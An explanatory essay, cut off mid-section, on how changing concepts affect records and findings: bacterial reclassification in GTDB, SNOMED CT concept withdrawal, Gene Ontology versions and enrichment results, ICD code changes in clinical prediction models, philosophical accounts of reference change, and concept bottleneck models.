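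By 2018 the database held 94,759 genomes. Its makers report in *Proposal of names for 329 higher rank taxa* that the new method changed the classification of 58 percent of the bacterial genomes and 93 percent of those from archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but form a separate domain of life.

The genus *Clostridium* had become what the team called a "dumping ground" for rod-shaped bacteria that form spores inside their cells. The team divided it into 121 genera in 29 families, according to the university's 2018 announcement, *Scientists 'fix' bacterial tree of life*. *Revisiting the Evolution and Taxonomy of Clostridia, a Phylogenomic Update* notes that molecular studies had already found great diversity within the genus in the 1970s. Taxonomists have also moved the gut pathogen *Clostridium difficile* to another genus, *Clostridioides*.

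The 58 percent figure overstates how much of the old classification was false. It includes changes of rank, and a group may change rank but keep exactly the same members. Even *Clostridium* was wrong only by the standard of ancestry, which most biologists regard as the natural basis for classification. Its members really were rod-shaped and did form spores, but their genomes showed that they did not belong together by descent.

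The genomes did not settle every question either. *GTDB release 10* (Parks, Chaumeil and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of bacterial phyla (the broadest groups) fell from 175 to 169 in the April 2025 release, which covers 715,230 bacterial genomes, because the curators merged several of them. The curators also reversed an earlier decision about *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. By overall genome similarity it belongs to the species *Escherichia coli*, but early releases divided *E. coli* to make room for separate *Shigella* species. Since 2022 the database has treated all of them as *E. coli*.

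For a doctor, the difference between a harmless *E. coli* and one that causes dysentery matters more than their common ancestry. Parks and colleagues report that a South African public health laboratory, using the database's software, misidentified two bacterial samples from meat as anthrax. The bacteria lacked the plasmids, small separate pieces of DNA, that carry the genes for the anthrax toxin and protective capsule. Bacteria can pass such genes to one another, so a tree built from inherited genes does not reliably show which bacteria carry them. The database's makers accept that it is currently inadequate for classifying pathogens and plan an extension for that purpose.

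## What happens to old records and past findings when a concept is changed?

When curators reclassify a bacterium, as the Genome Taxonomy Database's curators did with *Shigella*, existing laboratory reports, patient files, gene databases and published studies still contain the old name. Anyone who uses these records later has to know what the old name meant and which current concept, if any, covers it.

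### How SNOMED CT withdraws a concept

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology, a curated ontology of more than 300,000 concepts for recording diagnoses, symptoms and procedures. Its editors do not delete a concept that they no longer want people to use, because patient records that cite its code would then become unreadable. They mark it as inactive, choose a reason from a fixed list and, where they can, link it to one or more successor concepts, which take over some or all of its meaning. SNOMED International's *Changes to Components*, a page of the terminology's editorial guide, sets out which links go with which reason. The main ones are:

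| Reason for withdrawal | Link | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| duplicate | same as | one |
| ambiguous | possibly equivalent to | usually two or more |
| erroneous | replaced by | one |
| outdated | replaced by | one |
| outdated | possibly replaced by | two or more |
| outdated | none | none |
| meaning unknown | none | none |

The names of the reasons for withdrawing a concept can be misleading. "Erroneous" means that the concept's name contained a mistake whose correction might change the meaning, not that a belief about disease was mistaken. Editors use "outdated" both when scientists find that what they took for one organism is really two and when doctors have simply stopped using a concept, so a reader cannot tell from the reason alone whether the old records were ever true.

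When editors withdraw an ambiguous concept, they have to work out everything a doctor might have meant by it. "Polycystic ovaries" could mean polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, or just ovaries with many cysts. SNOMED CT had a concept only for the syndrome, so the editors created one for the ovaries and linked the withdrawn concept to both. SNOMED International's *Ambiguous Concept*, which describes this case, asks editors to do the same even for a meaning with no clinical use, and then to withdraw the new concept too, because otherwise nobody could analyse the old records properly. The editorial guide is less strict and allows a single successor if the other meaning has little clinical use. This keeps the terminology tidier, but if a doctor intended the other meaning, the record now leads to the wrong concept.

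A concept's name may not state its whole meaning. For example, one old code described the position of a baby's head during labour. The editors traced it to the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), where a closely related code stood under "obstructed labor", so the old code had implied an obstruction that its name did not mention.

Editors may later withdraw a replacement concept too. If concept A might be equivalent to B or C, and editors then withdraw B because it could mean either D or E, A might be equivalent to C, D or E. Each ambiguous step can add candidates, and no edit to the terminology can show which one applied to a particular patient.

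The Gene Ontology has a simpler scheme with two tags for withdrawn terms. "Replaced by" gives a term that software can substitute automatically. "Consider" gives possible substitutes that a curator must check first.

### Concept permanence

Successor links are reliable only if each code has kept a single meaning. Cimino's *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (1998) calls this requirement concept permanence. Editors may rename a concept or mark it inactive, but they must not change its meaning.

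In one of Cimino's examples, editors add a concept for percutaneous pacemakers, which work through the skin. They can then rename the old concept "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker", because that is what it meant all along. In the other example, they cannot rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because a doctor who recorded it in 1980 had ruled out hepatitis A and B but had not identified another virus. Many of these patients did have hepatitis C, but the records do not show which ones. The old concept therefore has to stay on file, even if doctors never use it again.

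SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies* adopts the general rule that a code must never change its meaning. Concepts defined by what is left over break this rule without anyone editing them. Suppose a list contains "hepatitis A", "hepatitis B" and "hepatitis, not elsewhere classified". Once editors add "hepatitis C", the leftover concept covers fewer patients, although its name and code stay the same. Cimino recommended banning such concepts, and SNOMED CT does not allow them.

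SNOMED CT has sometimes broken that rule. Ceusters and Mullin, in *Expanding Evolutionary Terminology Auditing with Historic Formal and Linguistic Intensions* (2019), traced 403,360 concepts through 34 versions. Only 19 percent of the changes to concepts' full names came with a documented reason. The researchers used a program to set aside harmless rewordings among the undocumented changes, then read a random sample of 200 of the remaining concepts. The meaning had clearly shifted in 15 of them.

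One of these concepts was renamed from "number of previous abortions" to "number of previous induced termination of pregnancy". Doctors often count miscarriages as abortions, so a woman whose two miscarriages were recorded under the old name would now seem to have ended two pregnancies deliberately. The rate of 15 in 200 applies only to the changes that the program could not explain, and most name changes were probably harmless. But a hospital that stores only the code and looks up its current name gets no warning that the meaning has changed.

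### Why a split is harder than a merge

If editors merge two concepts because they name the same thing, every old record has one correct new label, so software can relabel them all without looking at any patient. If editors split a concept in two, the old label could correspond to either new one, and the record may never have contained the information needed to choose between them.

A merge can still destroy information if somebody overwrites the old labels. If editors later decide the two concepts were different, undoing the merge is then as hard as splitting a concept. Keeping the original code beside the new one avoids this problem with little extra effort.

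Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of infection with one organism, which microbiologists later recognise as two species. 700 patients had species A and 300 had species B, but the records do not distinguish the two species.

The hospital could move all the records to A, the more common species. This would make 700 records correct and 300 false, and the false ones would distort findings about A. If an antibiotic cures 90 percent of infections with A but only 30 percent of those with B, the relabelled records would show a cure rate for A of 72 percent (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30), which is wrong for both species. The records would also show no cases of B before the split.

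If the hospital keeps a broader concept, "infection with A or B", all 1,000 records are true. The hospital can still count infections with either species and compare them with infections by other organisms. But it cannot use these records to find out whether A and B respond differently to treatment, which may have been the reason for the split.

If recent tests show that about 70 percent of such infections are A, it is safer for the hospital to keep the broad label on old records and store the 70 percent as an estimate for the whole group than to label the records at random in that proportion. Random labeling would get the totals about right, but on average it would label 210 patients with A as B and 210 patients with B as A. That is 420 wrong records, compared with 300 if the hospital labeled them all A.

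The hospital can also return to the original evidence. If the laboratory still has frozen samples from 600 of the patients, and an accurate test identifies the species in each, those 600 records become precise and the other 400 keep the broad label. But the tested samples may not be typical. If the laboratory mainly kept samples from severe cases, and B causes more severe illness, B will be more common among the 600 than among all 1,000 patients.

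| Approach | Correct species | Wrong species | Broad label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| move all to species A | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| assign at random, 70 to 30 | 580 on average | 420 on average | 0 |
| keep "A or B" | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| test 600 stored samples | 600 | 0 | 400 |

Gene Ontology curators can often return to the evidence more easily than hospital staff can. Each annotation cites a source, so after a term is split, a curator can reread the paper and see which new term fits. That takes time, and the paper may not settle the question if the researchers had no reason to draw the distinction.

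### Do old findings survive?

A published finding may rest on thousands of annotations. In enrichment analysis, a common example, researchers measure which genes become more or less active in a disease, then check which Gene Ontology terms appear among those genes more often than chance would explain. If 5 percent of all human genes are linked to "immune response" but 20 percent of the genes on the list are, the disease probably involves the immune system. The same list of genes can give a different result with a different version of the ontology or the annotations.

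Tomczak and colleagues measured how much it depends on them. They took gene lists from 104 analyses covering 92 diseases and more than 23,000 human samples, and reran the enrichment analysis for each list with yearly versions of the ontology and the annotations from 2004 to 2015. They compared each set of significant terms with the set from the March 2015 versions, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of terms in both sets divided by the number in either:

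J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

An index of 1 means the two sets of results are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. If each set has ten terms and they share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. In comparisons by Tomczak and colleagues, old annotations changed the results more than the old ontology did. With the January 2015 annotations and the 2004 ontology, the median index was 0.27. With the 2015 ontology and annotations from any year up to 2010, the median was between 0.038 and 0.1.

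Even the 0.27 does not measure the effect of correcting wrong concepts, because much of the difference between the 2004 and 2015 results may come from concepts missing from the 2004 ontology. That ontology had only about 40 percent as many terms as the 2015 one. If the significant terms of 2015 were a fair sample of the 2015 ontology, an analysis with the 2004 version could have found at most about 40 percent of them, even if every term it contained was sound.

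Influenza illustrates both effects. Scientists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the virus by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein that switches on many defensive genes. An analysis of genes that change their activity in influenza should therefore find the term "response to interferon-gamma". But the Gene Ontology had no such term until March 2008, and up to 2011 only 15 human genes were linked to it. Only two of these were among the 967 genes on the influenza list. The 2012 version linked 87 genes to the term, which then became significant for the first time.

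The scheme was thus incomplete until 2008, and a researcher would have missed the finding for four more years because the records were incomplete too. Tomczak and colleagues think the 2009 influenza pandemic prompted the research that filled the gap. The term "cell cycle" shows the effect of annotations more clearly, because it had existed since 2001 but did not become significant for either of the two cancers they examined in detail until 2008.

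An earlier study reached a more reassuring conclusion. Groß, Hartung and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of ontology evolution on functional analyses*, reran two analyses from 2007, one of primate genes and one of rodent genes, with versions from 2003 to 2010. They measured overlap with the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared terms divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It gives higher values than the Jaccard index for the same pair of sets, but a Dice value *D* converts exactly to a Jaccard value, *D*/(2 − *D*). On the Jaccard scale, the results from the two studies are:

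| Analysis | Versions compared | Only ontology changed | Only annotations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groß and colleagues, primates | 2007 and 2010 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Groß and colleagues, rodents | 2007 and 2010 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Tomczak and colleagues, median | 2004 and 2015 | 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.10 up to 2010 |

The choice of index explains only part of the disagreement. Fewer changes can also happen in three years than in eleven. The ontology mattered more than the annotations in the primate analysis, and the reverse was true in the rodent analysis. Two analyses are too few to show what is typical.

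Groß and colleagues called the results stable mainly because they also counted related terms as agreement. They grouped significant terms that were direct neighbours in the ontology into regions, and treated a region as preserved if at least one of its terms was still significant. This makes sense when "response to stress" drops out of the results but a closely related term remains, since a biologist would draw much the same conclusion. On this measure, the primate result was perfectly stable and the rodent result scored 0.875.

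The measure is lenient, however. The rodent analysis had 23 significant terms in 2007, and only eight were still significant in 2010. The largest region, "response to stimulus", counted as preserved even though it lost 13 terms and kept six. Groß and colleagues traced three of the 15 lost terms directly to merges in the ontology, while most of the others had lost or gained many annotations. They also acknowledge that a whole region, on the breakdown of substances in the body, lost its significance, which a biologist would have noticed.

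Results from a much larger sample were mixed. In *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology* (2018), Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis present GOTrack, a system for checking old results against newer versions of the ontology. They used it on more than 2,500 published lists of human genes, comparing the results each list would have given around the time of publication with those it gave in a current version. They decided how much overlap counted as stability by comparing randomly paired lists. By this standard, 53 percent of the lists gave significantly stable results, although nine in ten were more than nine years old.

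The results of new work can also depend on which version of a concept scheme it uses. In 2020, a widely cited study mapped which human proteins the proteins of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, attach to. Chen, Takes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology* (2024), found that the study's enrichment analysis had used a 2017 version of the Gene Ontology. They repeated the analysis with versions from March 2020 and September 2023, and compared the 20 highest-ranked terms for each of 17 viral proteins. Between the 2017 and 2023 results, the Jaccard index (the number of terms on both lists divided by the number on either) was below 0.5 for 13 of the 17 proteins.

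The list of terms for the protein Nsp9 changed most. In 2020, 13 of its top 20 terms were the same as in 2017 (an index of 0.481), and in 2023 only one was (0.025). But the biological meaning changed less than the terms themselves did. The 2017 terms concerned RNA transport, among other things, and the later ones included transport into and out of the nucleus and RNA location. A list cut off at 20 can also change because terms swap ranks. Chen and colleagues updated the ontology and annotations together, so we can't tell from their results which update caused the changes.

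Together, the experiments are a good reason to rerun an old analysis before relying on it, but they do not show that most old findings were false. Many of the differences come from new annotations, which can reveal something an earlier analysis missed without contradicting what it found. None of the studies separates out the terms that editors withdrew as mistaken.

### Prediction models when the codes change

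In October 2015 American hospitals and insurers switched from ICD-9-CM, the American version of ICD-9, to ICD-10-CM, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to over 71,000. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) report in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* that only 5 percent of the old codes map one to one onto new ones. Statisticians usually combine the codes into broader categories, such as "heart attack", which should reduce the effect of the switch.

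Ellis and colleagues checked this with the insurance claims of more than 18 million people. In two widely used sets of categories, about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20 percent at the switch. In the set that the US health department uses to adjust payments to insurers, recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5 percent because the department had begun in 2015 to include a common type that shows up less clearly on an electrocardiogram. The other set had already counted that type as a heart attack, and showed no meaningful change.

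A model trained before such a switch may fail simply because it has never seen the new codes. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues built models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours before it begins. They trained the models on a Boston hospital's intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on records from later years. The inputs imitated those of a commercial model from Epic Systems, which is not public, and included nine chronic conditions identified by ICD codes.

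The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. They then retrained the models without the ICD codes:

| Model | ICD codes among inputs | AUC in 2008–2010 | AUC in 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent neural network | yes | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| recurrent neural network | no | 0.716 | 0.671 |
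| logistic regression | yes | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| logistic regression | no | 0.715 | 0.633 |

The neural network ended up barely better than guessing with the codes, but kept most of its accuracy without them. The codes had added little even when the network was trained and tested on a random mixture of years, where it scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without. But the logistic regression, a much simpler model, declined by about the same amount either way, so the coding change cannot explain its loss. Among other changes at the hospital, staff took fewer samples for infection early in a patient's stay, which affected when the patient met the definition of sepsis.

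Changing the codes can do this even when the concepts stay the same. In 2008 the same hospital replaced its record-keeping software, and the code for heart rate went from 211 to 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models to predict which patients would die in intensive care. They retrained the models for each year on all earlier data, but the models treated the two codes as unrelated measurements and could not apply what they had learned about one to the other. The AUC of one type of model, a random forest, fell by as much as 0.29.

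Nestor and colleagues remedied this with a better human concept scheme. They had experts group the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed into a single input. With this grouping, the random forest's largest fall was 0.06, and the other three types of model also lost less than before. Automatic grouping, which matched the measurements' written descriptions to an existing medical vocabulary, helped some models but not others.

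A model can also keep working after the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 if its codes are translated carefully. *Risk adjustment performance of Charlson and Elixhauser comorbidities* compares two standard measures that use a patient's other recorded illnesses to predict their risk of death. In Canadian hospital data, both worked about as well with ICD-10 codes as with ICD-9 codes in all five groups of patients. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* reports an AUC of 0.784 for a model of deaths among heart patients under ICD-9-CM and 0.788 for its ICD-10 counterpart. In both studies, people had worked out which new codes to use, which no one had done for the models in the sepsis experiment.

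Old and new records may not be comparable even when they use the same name for a concept. *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* reports that 85 percent of patients with an ICD-10-CM code for a suicide attempt had made one, according to their notes, compared with about 59 percent in the same team's earlier check of ICD-9-CM codes. A model trained on both sets of records would have a single "suicide attempt" label whose reliability depended on the year.

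Old records can still help train a new model if the model uses each code's written description rather than treating the code as an arbitrary symbol. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, built a model that predicts diagnosis codes from a doctor's notes and the codes' descriptions, so it can learn from ICD-9 and ICD-10 records together. A patient's record under an old code for a rare disease can then help the model predict a new code with a similar description.

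Liu and Nguyen tested the model on about 18,000 ICD-10 codes that each appeared fewer than ten times in the data. Adding the ICD-9 records raised its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of correct codes it finds, from 8.4 to 10.7 out of 100, which is still very low. They cite Fung and colleagues (2021), who found that fewer than a quarter of ICD-9 codes have an exact match in ICD-10, and suggest that the benefit therefore came from related meanings. They did not test this explanation separately, and some of the gain may come from having more doctors' notes to learn from.

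## What did a concept refer to before it was split?

When one name turns out to cover two species, a hospital can keep its old records true by reading the name as "A or B". An instruction that uses such a name is harder to interpret, because someone has to act on it. Suppose that in 1700 the founder of a Chinese temple orders that every offering bowl be made of jade. The jade the founder knows is a mineral now called nephrite. A century later, a trader offers the temple bowls of jadeite, a different mineral that looks and feels much the same. The priest needs to know whether the founder's word covers these bowls, excludes them or leaves the matter open.

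### One word for two quantities

Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, which is the pull of gravity on it. At the Earth's surface the two rise and fall together, so the way people used "heavier than" did little to settle which one they meant. The philosopher Hartry Field discusses this example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. A 30-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10-kilogram rock on Earth but only about half the weight, because the Moon's gravity is a sixth of the Earth's. Field holds that there is no fact about whether the Moon rock was "heavier" in the old sense. But a rock with both more mass and more weight than another was certainly heavier.

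Field says the old phrase "sort of stood for" each relation. He finds it hard to accept that it stood for nothing, because then nobody before Newton ever said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another.

Field first worked out the idea for a later split, in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Einstein's theory of relativity separates two quantities that Newton's physics treats as one. Proper mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, *m*, is momentum divided by velocity, and it grows with speed:

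*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two quantities are almost equal, so Newton could not have distinguished them by measurement. His definition of mass doesn't distinguish them either. *The Most Famous Equation* quotes it as a measure of matter "that arises from its density and volume jointly", but density is itself usually defined as mass per unit of volume.

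Field's answer is that Newton's "mass" partially denoted, or partially referred to, both quantities. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. Otherwise it is neither. For example, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram that moves at 60 percent of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Compare it with two bodies at rest:

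| Sentence | Read as proper mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.5 kg body at rest has more mass than the moving body | true | true | true |
| A 1.1 kg body at rest has more mass than the moving body | true | false | unsettled |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | unsettled |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | true | false | unsettled |
| Both of the last two sentences hold | false | false | false |

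Newtonian physicists believed both general laws in the table. Neither law is false by itself, but no single quantity obeys both, so the combination is false on either reading.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought the two theories differed more deeply. Physicists often derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by assuming low speeds. *Meaning spaces* quotes Kuhn calling this derivation "spurious" because the resulting laws are not really Newton's. He held that "mass" refers to different things in the two theories, so a physicist cannot simply check Newton's statements against the new theory. Under Field's rule, a physicist can do so wherever the two readings agree, which includes nearly everything engineers say about bridges.

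Nobody can apply the rule until someone has found the two readings. Field accepts that future physicists may draw distinctions we miss, in which case some of our own words are already indeterminate without our knowing it. Later usage also does not show what the earlier word meant. Physicists still argue about whether to keep the concept of relativistic mass, and Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, calls the campaign against it "inexplicable and worrisome". If the campaign succeeds, "mass" will mean proper mass from then on, but that will not show that Newton meant proper mass.

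### Phlogiston, one use at a time

Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb no more phlogiston. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. The gas was oxygen, but Priestley took it to be air without its phlogiston and named it "dephlogisticated air".

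When Priestley reported that a mouse lived longer in dephlogisticated air than in ordinary air, he seems to have said something true about oxygen, even though there is no phlogiston and so no air with the phlogiston taken out. Philip Kitcher argues in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) that what the phrase referred to could change from one use to the next, depending on what the speaker mainly intended at that moment. It referred to oxygen when Priestley meant the gas in the jar, and to nothing when he meant whatever is left after phlogiston leaves the air.

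Field thinks Newton's word "mass" has the same two possible referents every time it occurs. Kitcher's approach fits a case like SNOMED CT's "polycystic ovaries" better, since one doctor may have meant the hormonal syndrome and another just the cysts.

It is hard to tell these uses apart. Suppose a chemist writes that candles burn brightly in dephlogisticated air because it has room for more phlogiston. The first half of the sentence seems to be about the gas itself and the second half about the theory, but the chemist would have denied meaning two things. A historian could choose whichever reading makes the chemist right, but that relies on knowledge the chemist did not have and may not match what he meant.

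Even a concept that refers to nothing can carry useful information. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang points out that phlogiston had detailed links to observations and practical operations. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) argues more generally that if an old theory and its successor both succeed in the same field, under certain conditions the parts responsible for the old theory's success correspond to something in the new one. Its examples are phlogiston and mass.

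A doctor today could therefore follow an old instruction to give a patient dephlogisticated air with a cylinder of oxygen. Nobody could literally follow an instruction to remove the phlogiston from a sickroom, but if its purpose was to make the air fit to breathe again, opening a window would do that.

### Gold and jade

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that there was often a right answer about whether an old word applied to something, even when nobody at the time could judge. He was writing about words for natural kinds, groups such as gold or water that seem to exist whether or not people name them. In his view, such a word normally applies to whatever has the same underlying structure as the ordinary samples around its speakers, even if they do not know what that structure is.

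Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that a modern test can tell from gold but no test of his time could. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam says he would have been wrong. The metal would have behaved differently from gold in some experiment, perhaps by separating into two metals when melted. Putnam thinks that if someone had shown Archimedes the experiment and explained the result, Archimedes would have agreed that the metal was not gold, so saying he was wrong does not force a modern definition on him.

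Putnam applied the same reasoning to an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, "XYZ". Our samples of water are H₂O, so XYZ is not water. But if both liquids had been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. Putnam compared this to jade, a word that applies to both jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, which contains calcium, magnesium and iron.

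In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte (2004) drew a different lesson from the history of the word. Jadeite began to reach China in quantity from Burma only in the late eighteenth century, long after people there had started using their word for nephrite. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, this put them in the position of a visitor to Putnam's planet. They had a word, samples with one structure, and a similar new substance with a different structure. By Putnam's account, they should have refused to call the new substance jade, but after a period of debate they extended the word to include it. LaPorte thinks either choice would have been legitimate, because the old meaning was vague about such a case.

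LaPorte also draws evidence from gem names. "Topaz" once applied only to yellow stones, but people extended it to blue stones of much the same composition. They did not extend "ruby" to blue sapphires, even though rubies and sapphires are both the mineral corundum. Shared composition therefore did not settle whether people would extend a name.

Longy, in *Do We Need Two Notions of Natural Kind*, objects that LaPorte's account does not explain jade either. "Jade" had all the features of a natural-kind word until the 1860s, when chemists distinguished the two minerals. Longy argues that it should still count as a natural-kind word by the main principles of the theories about such words. Longy therefore separates scientific natural kinds from common ones. On this view, jade can be one kind for ordinary speakers and two for chemists, but a jeweller and a chemist who receive an order for jade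 may still need to ask which kind is meant.

### The order in which cases arrive

People may extend a word without noticing that they have made a choice. In *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), Mark Wilson imagines islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. When one flies in and lands, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. If they had first found one crashed in the jungle, with its crew living inside, they would have called it a house. In either case they would think they were using their words as they always had. Since the same earlier usage could have led to either result, Wilson concludes that it had not already made the word "bird" apply to aeroplanes.

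This can happen even when everyone applies the same rule correctly. Suppose things lie on a similarity scale from 0, a sparrow, to 10, a hut, and people give each new thing the name of the most similar thing already named. They first meet something at 4, which is closer to the sparrow, so they call it a bird. They then call something at 5.5 a bird because it is closest to the thing at 4, and something at 7 a bird because it is closest to the thing at 5.5. If the same things arrive in reverse order, the one at 7 is named first and is closer to the hut, so all three are called houses.

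The Gene Ontology may contain a real example. "Gametogenesis" kept its animal meaning when plant biologists joined the project. If the project had started with plants, the animal process might have needed a new name instead.

### Discovery or decision?

Putnam's reasoning supports the view that the old meaning fixes the new verdict:

1. People intend a word to apply to whatever shares the underlying nature of their samples.
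2. The samples have that nature whether or not anyone knows what it is.
3. A new case either shares it or does not.
4. Therefore the word already applied to the new case, or already failed to, and people can only discover which.

The first premise is the weak point because samples share many properties, and someone has to decide which ones count. Putnam concedes that which properties are "important" depends on people's interests. LaPorte gives the example of a planet whose ocean consists of heavy water, in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces the ordinary kind. *Dwatery Ocean* (Massimi 2012) disputes the example but reports LaPorte's conclusion that we did not discover that heavy water is a kind of water. Heavy water has the same chemical formula as ordinary water only if we ignore the difference between forms of hydrogen. Someone who only wanted to know what water consists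 of might never have considered whether heavy water counts as water.

LaPorte and Wilson support the view that the new verdict is partly a choice:

1. Past usage, samples and intentions sometimes allow more than one way of extending a word.
2. In such a case, each way is consistent with everything that earlier speakers settled.
3. Therefore nothing made one verdict correct in advance, and later speakers partly decide it.

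If this held for every new case, nobody could have misapplied a word to something they did not yet understand. A merchant who sold Archimedes the false gold could say that it had been an open question at the time whether the word "gold" applied to it. LaPorte's argument requires only that some cases be open, but Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, gives a reason to think such cases are uncommon. Papineau accepts that the definitions of scientific terms are imprecise, but argues that this usually leaves no doubt about what the terms refer to, and that a term needs refining only when there is such doubt. A debate among speakers does not prove that their case is one of these exceptions, since people also debate matters of fact.

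Archimedes and the islanders suggest a way to separate the cases. The test is whether the earlier speakers, if told everything now known, would reach the same verdict whatever order they heard it in. If they would, as Archimedes probably would about the false gold, the old meaning very likely settled the verdict. If their verdict would depend on what they heard first, the old meaning did not settle it. Historians can only estimate the answer from evidence such as what people used the thing for and which differences they already cared about.

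If the founder wanted the same stone that earlier temples had used, whatever it was, the order excludes jadeite and the priest should refuse it. If the founder cared only about how the bowls looked and felt, jadeite would do. If the surviving evidence supports neither answer, more research into the word will not help, and the priest has to decide from the order's purpose or ask someone with authority over the temple. The priest would be wise to record this as a decision, so that later priests do not mistake it for something the founder said.

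Field's rule may let the priest avoid the question for a while. A nephrite bowl satisfies the order whether "jade" means nephrite alone or both minerals, so the priest can keep buying nephrite. If the founder had banned jade from the kitchen, keeping out both minerals would comply on either reading. But if the founder had ordered the temple to sell all its jade and nothing else, selling a jadeite bowl would break the order if "jade" means nephrite alone, and keeping it would break the order if "jade" means both minerals.

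## What does a trained model do when its human concepts are incomplete?

The priest can look beyond the word "jade" to the founder's purpose, but a concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from its concept scores. If its concepts leave out something the answer depends on, the model will either make more mistakes or pass the missing information to the answer in some other way.

### Completeness

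Suppose a network has to tell lizards from newts, and its only concepts are "four legs", "long tail" and "lays eggs". Most lizards and newts have all three. If the photographs with these features are split evenly between lizards and newts, someone who knows only the concepts has to guess. Seeing the photograph as well would let them look for scales, which newts lack.

Information theory measures such differences in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which it still does so for somebody who already knows a third thing. If *X* is the input, *Y* the answer and *C* the true values of the concepts, then

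I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *C*)

Here H(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the concepts, and H(*Y* | *X*, *C*) is the uncertainty that remains if that person also sees the input. In the example, the first is one bit and the second is zero, so the photographs hold one bit of information about the answer that the concepts lack. If the designers add the concept "scales", both terms become zero.

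A set of concepts is complete for a task when I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts *C* are known, the input *X* adds almost no information about the answer *Y*. A set can be complete for one task and not for another. For example, the three concepts above are enough to tell lizards from snakes.

A set of concept labels can be complete even when some of the labels are false. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, which are wrong for some individual birds. But as Espinosa Zarlenga points out, the labels are complete by construction, because each species has its own combination of them.

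Few real data sets have labels for every concept a later task will need, because labels are expensive and nobody can list all those concepts in advance. Some researchers have language models propose and label the concepts instead, but in the researchers' own tests the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

### Losing accuracy or hiding information

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained several designs on the bird photographs, once with all 112 concepts and once with a random quarter of them. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which each design named the right species:

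| Design | All concepts | A quarter of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| plain bottleneck, trained jointly | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| bottleneck with a side channel | 73.7 | 72.1 |

All of these scores, including the ordinary network's, are lower than in Koh and colleagues' tests, so they are comparable only with one another. Removing most of the concepts lowered the plain bottleneck's score by more than 14 percentage points and the side-channel design's score by less than two.

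Even a plain bottleneck can carry hidden information in its concept scores. A score is a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 usually counts as "present". Suppose a jointly trained network gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for one black-winged species and 0.75 for another. Both scores correctly mark the wings as black, but the second part of the network can use the difference in scores to tell the two species apart, even though nothing about their wings distinguishes them.

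Correcting such a score can make the answer worse. In another of the 2025 tests, a plain bottleneck had to recognise 50 kinds of animal from a tenth of the usual 85 concepts. It was right 76.3 percent of the time with its own scores, but 69.6 percent of the time when the researchers set every concept to its true value. Setting a score to exactly 0 or 1 most likely erased information the network had stored in the decimals.

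### Two kinds of leakage and four causes

Because true concepts are often correlated, a concept's score may carry some information about other things without any leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore compare the score with the true concept. Writing *C*ᵢ for the true value of concept *i* and *Ĉ*ᵢ for the model's representation of it, they distinguish:

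- *leakage about the task*, where the representation tells more about the answer than the true concept does: I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)
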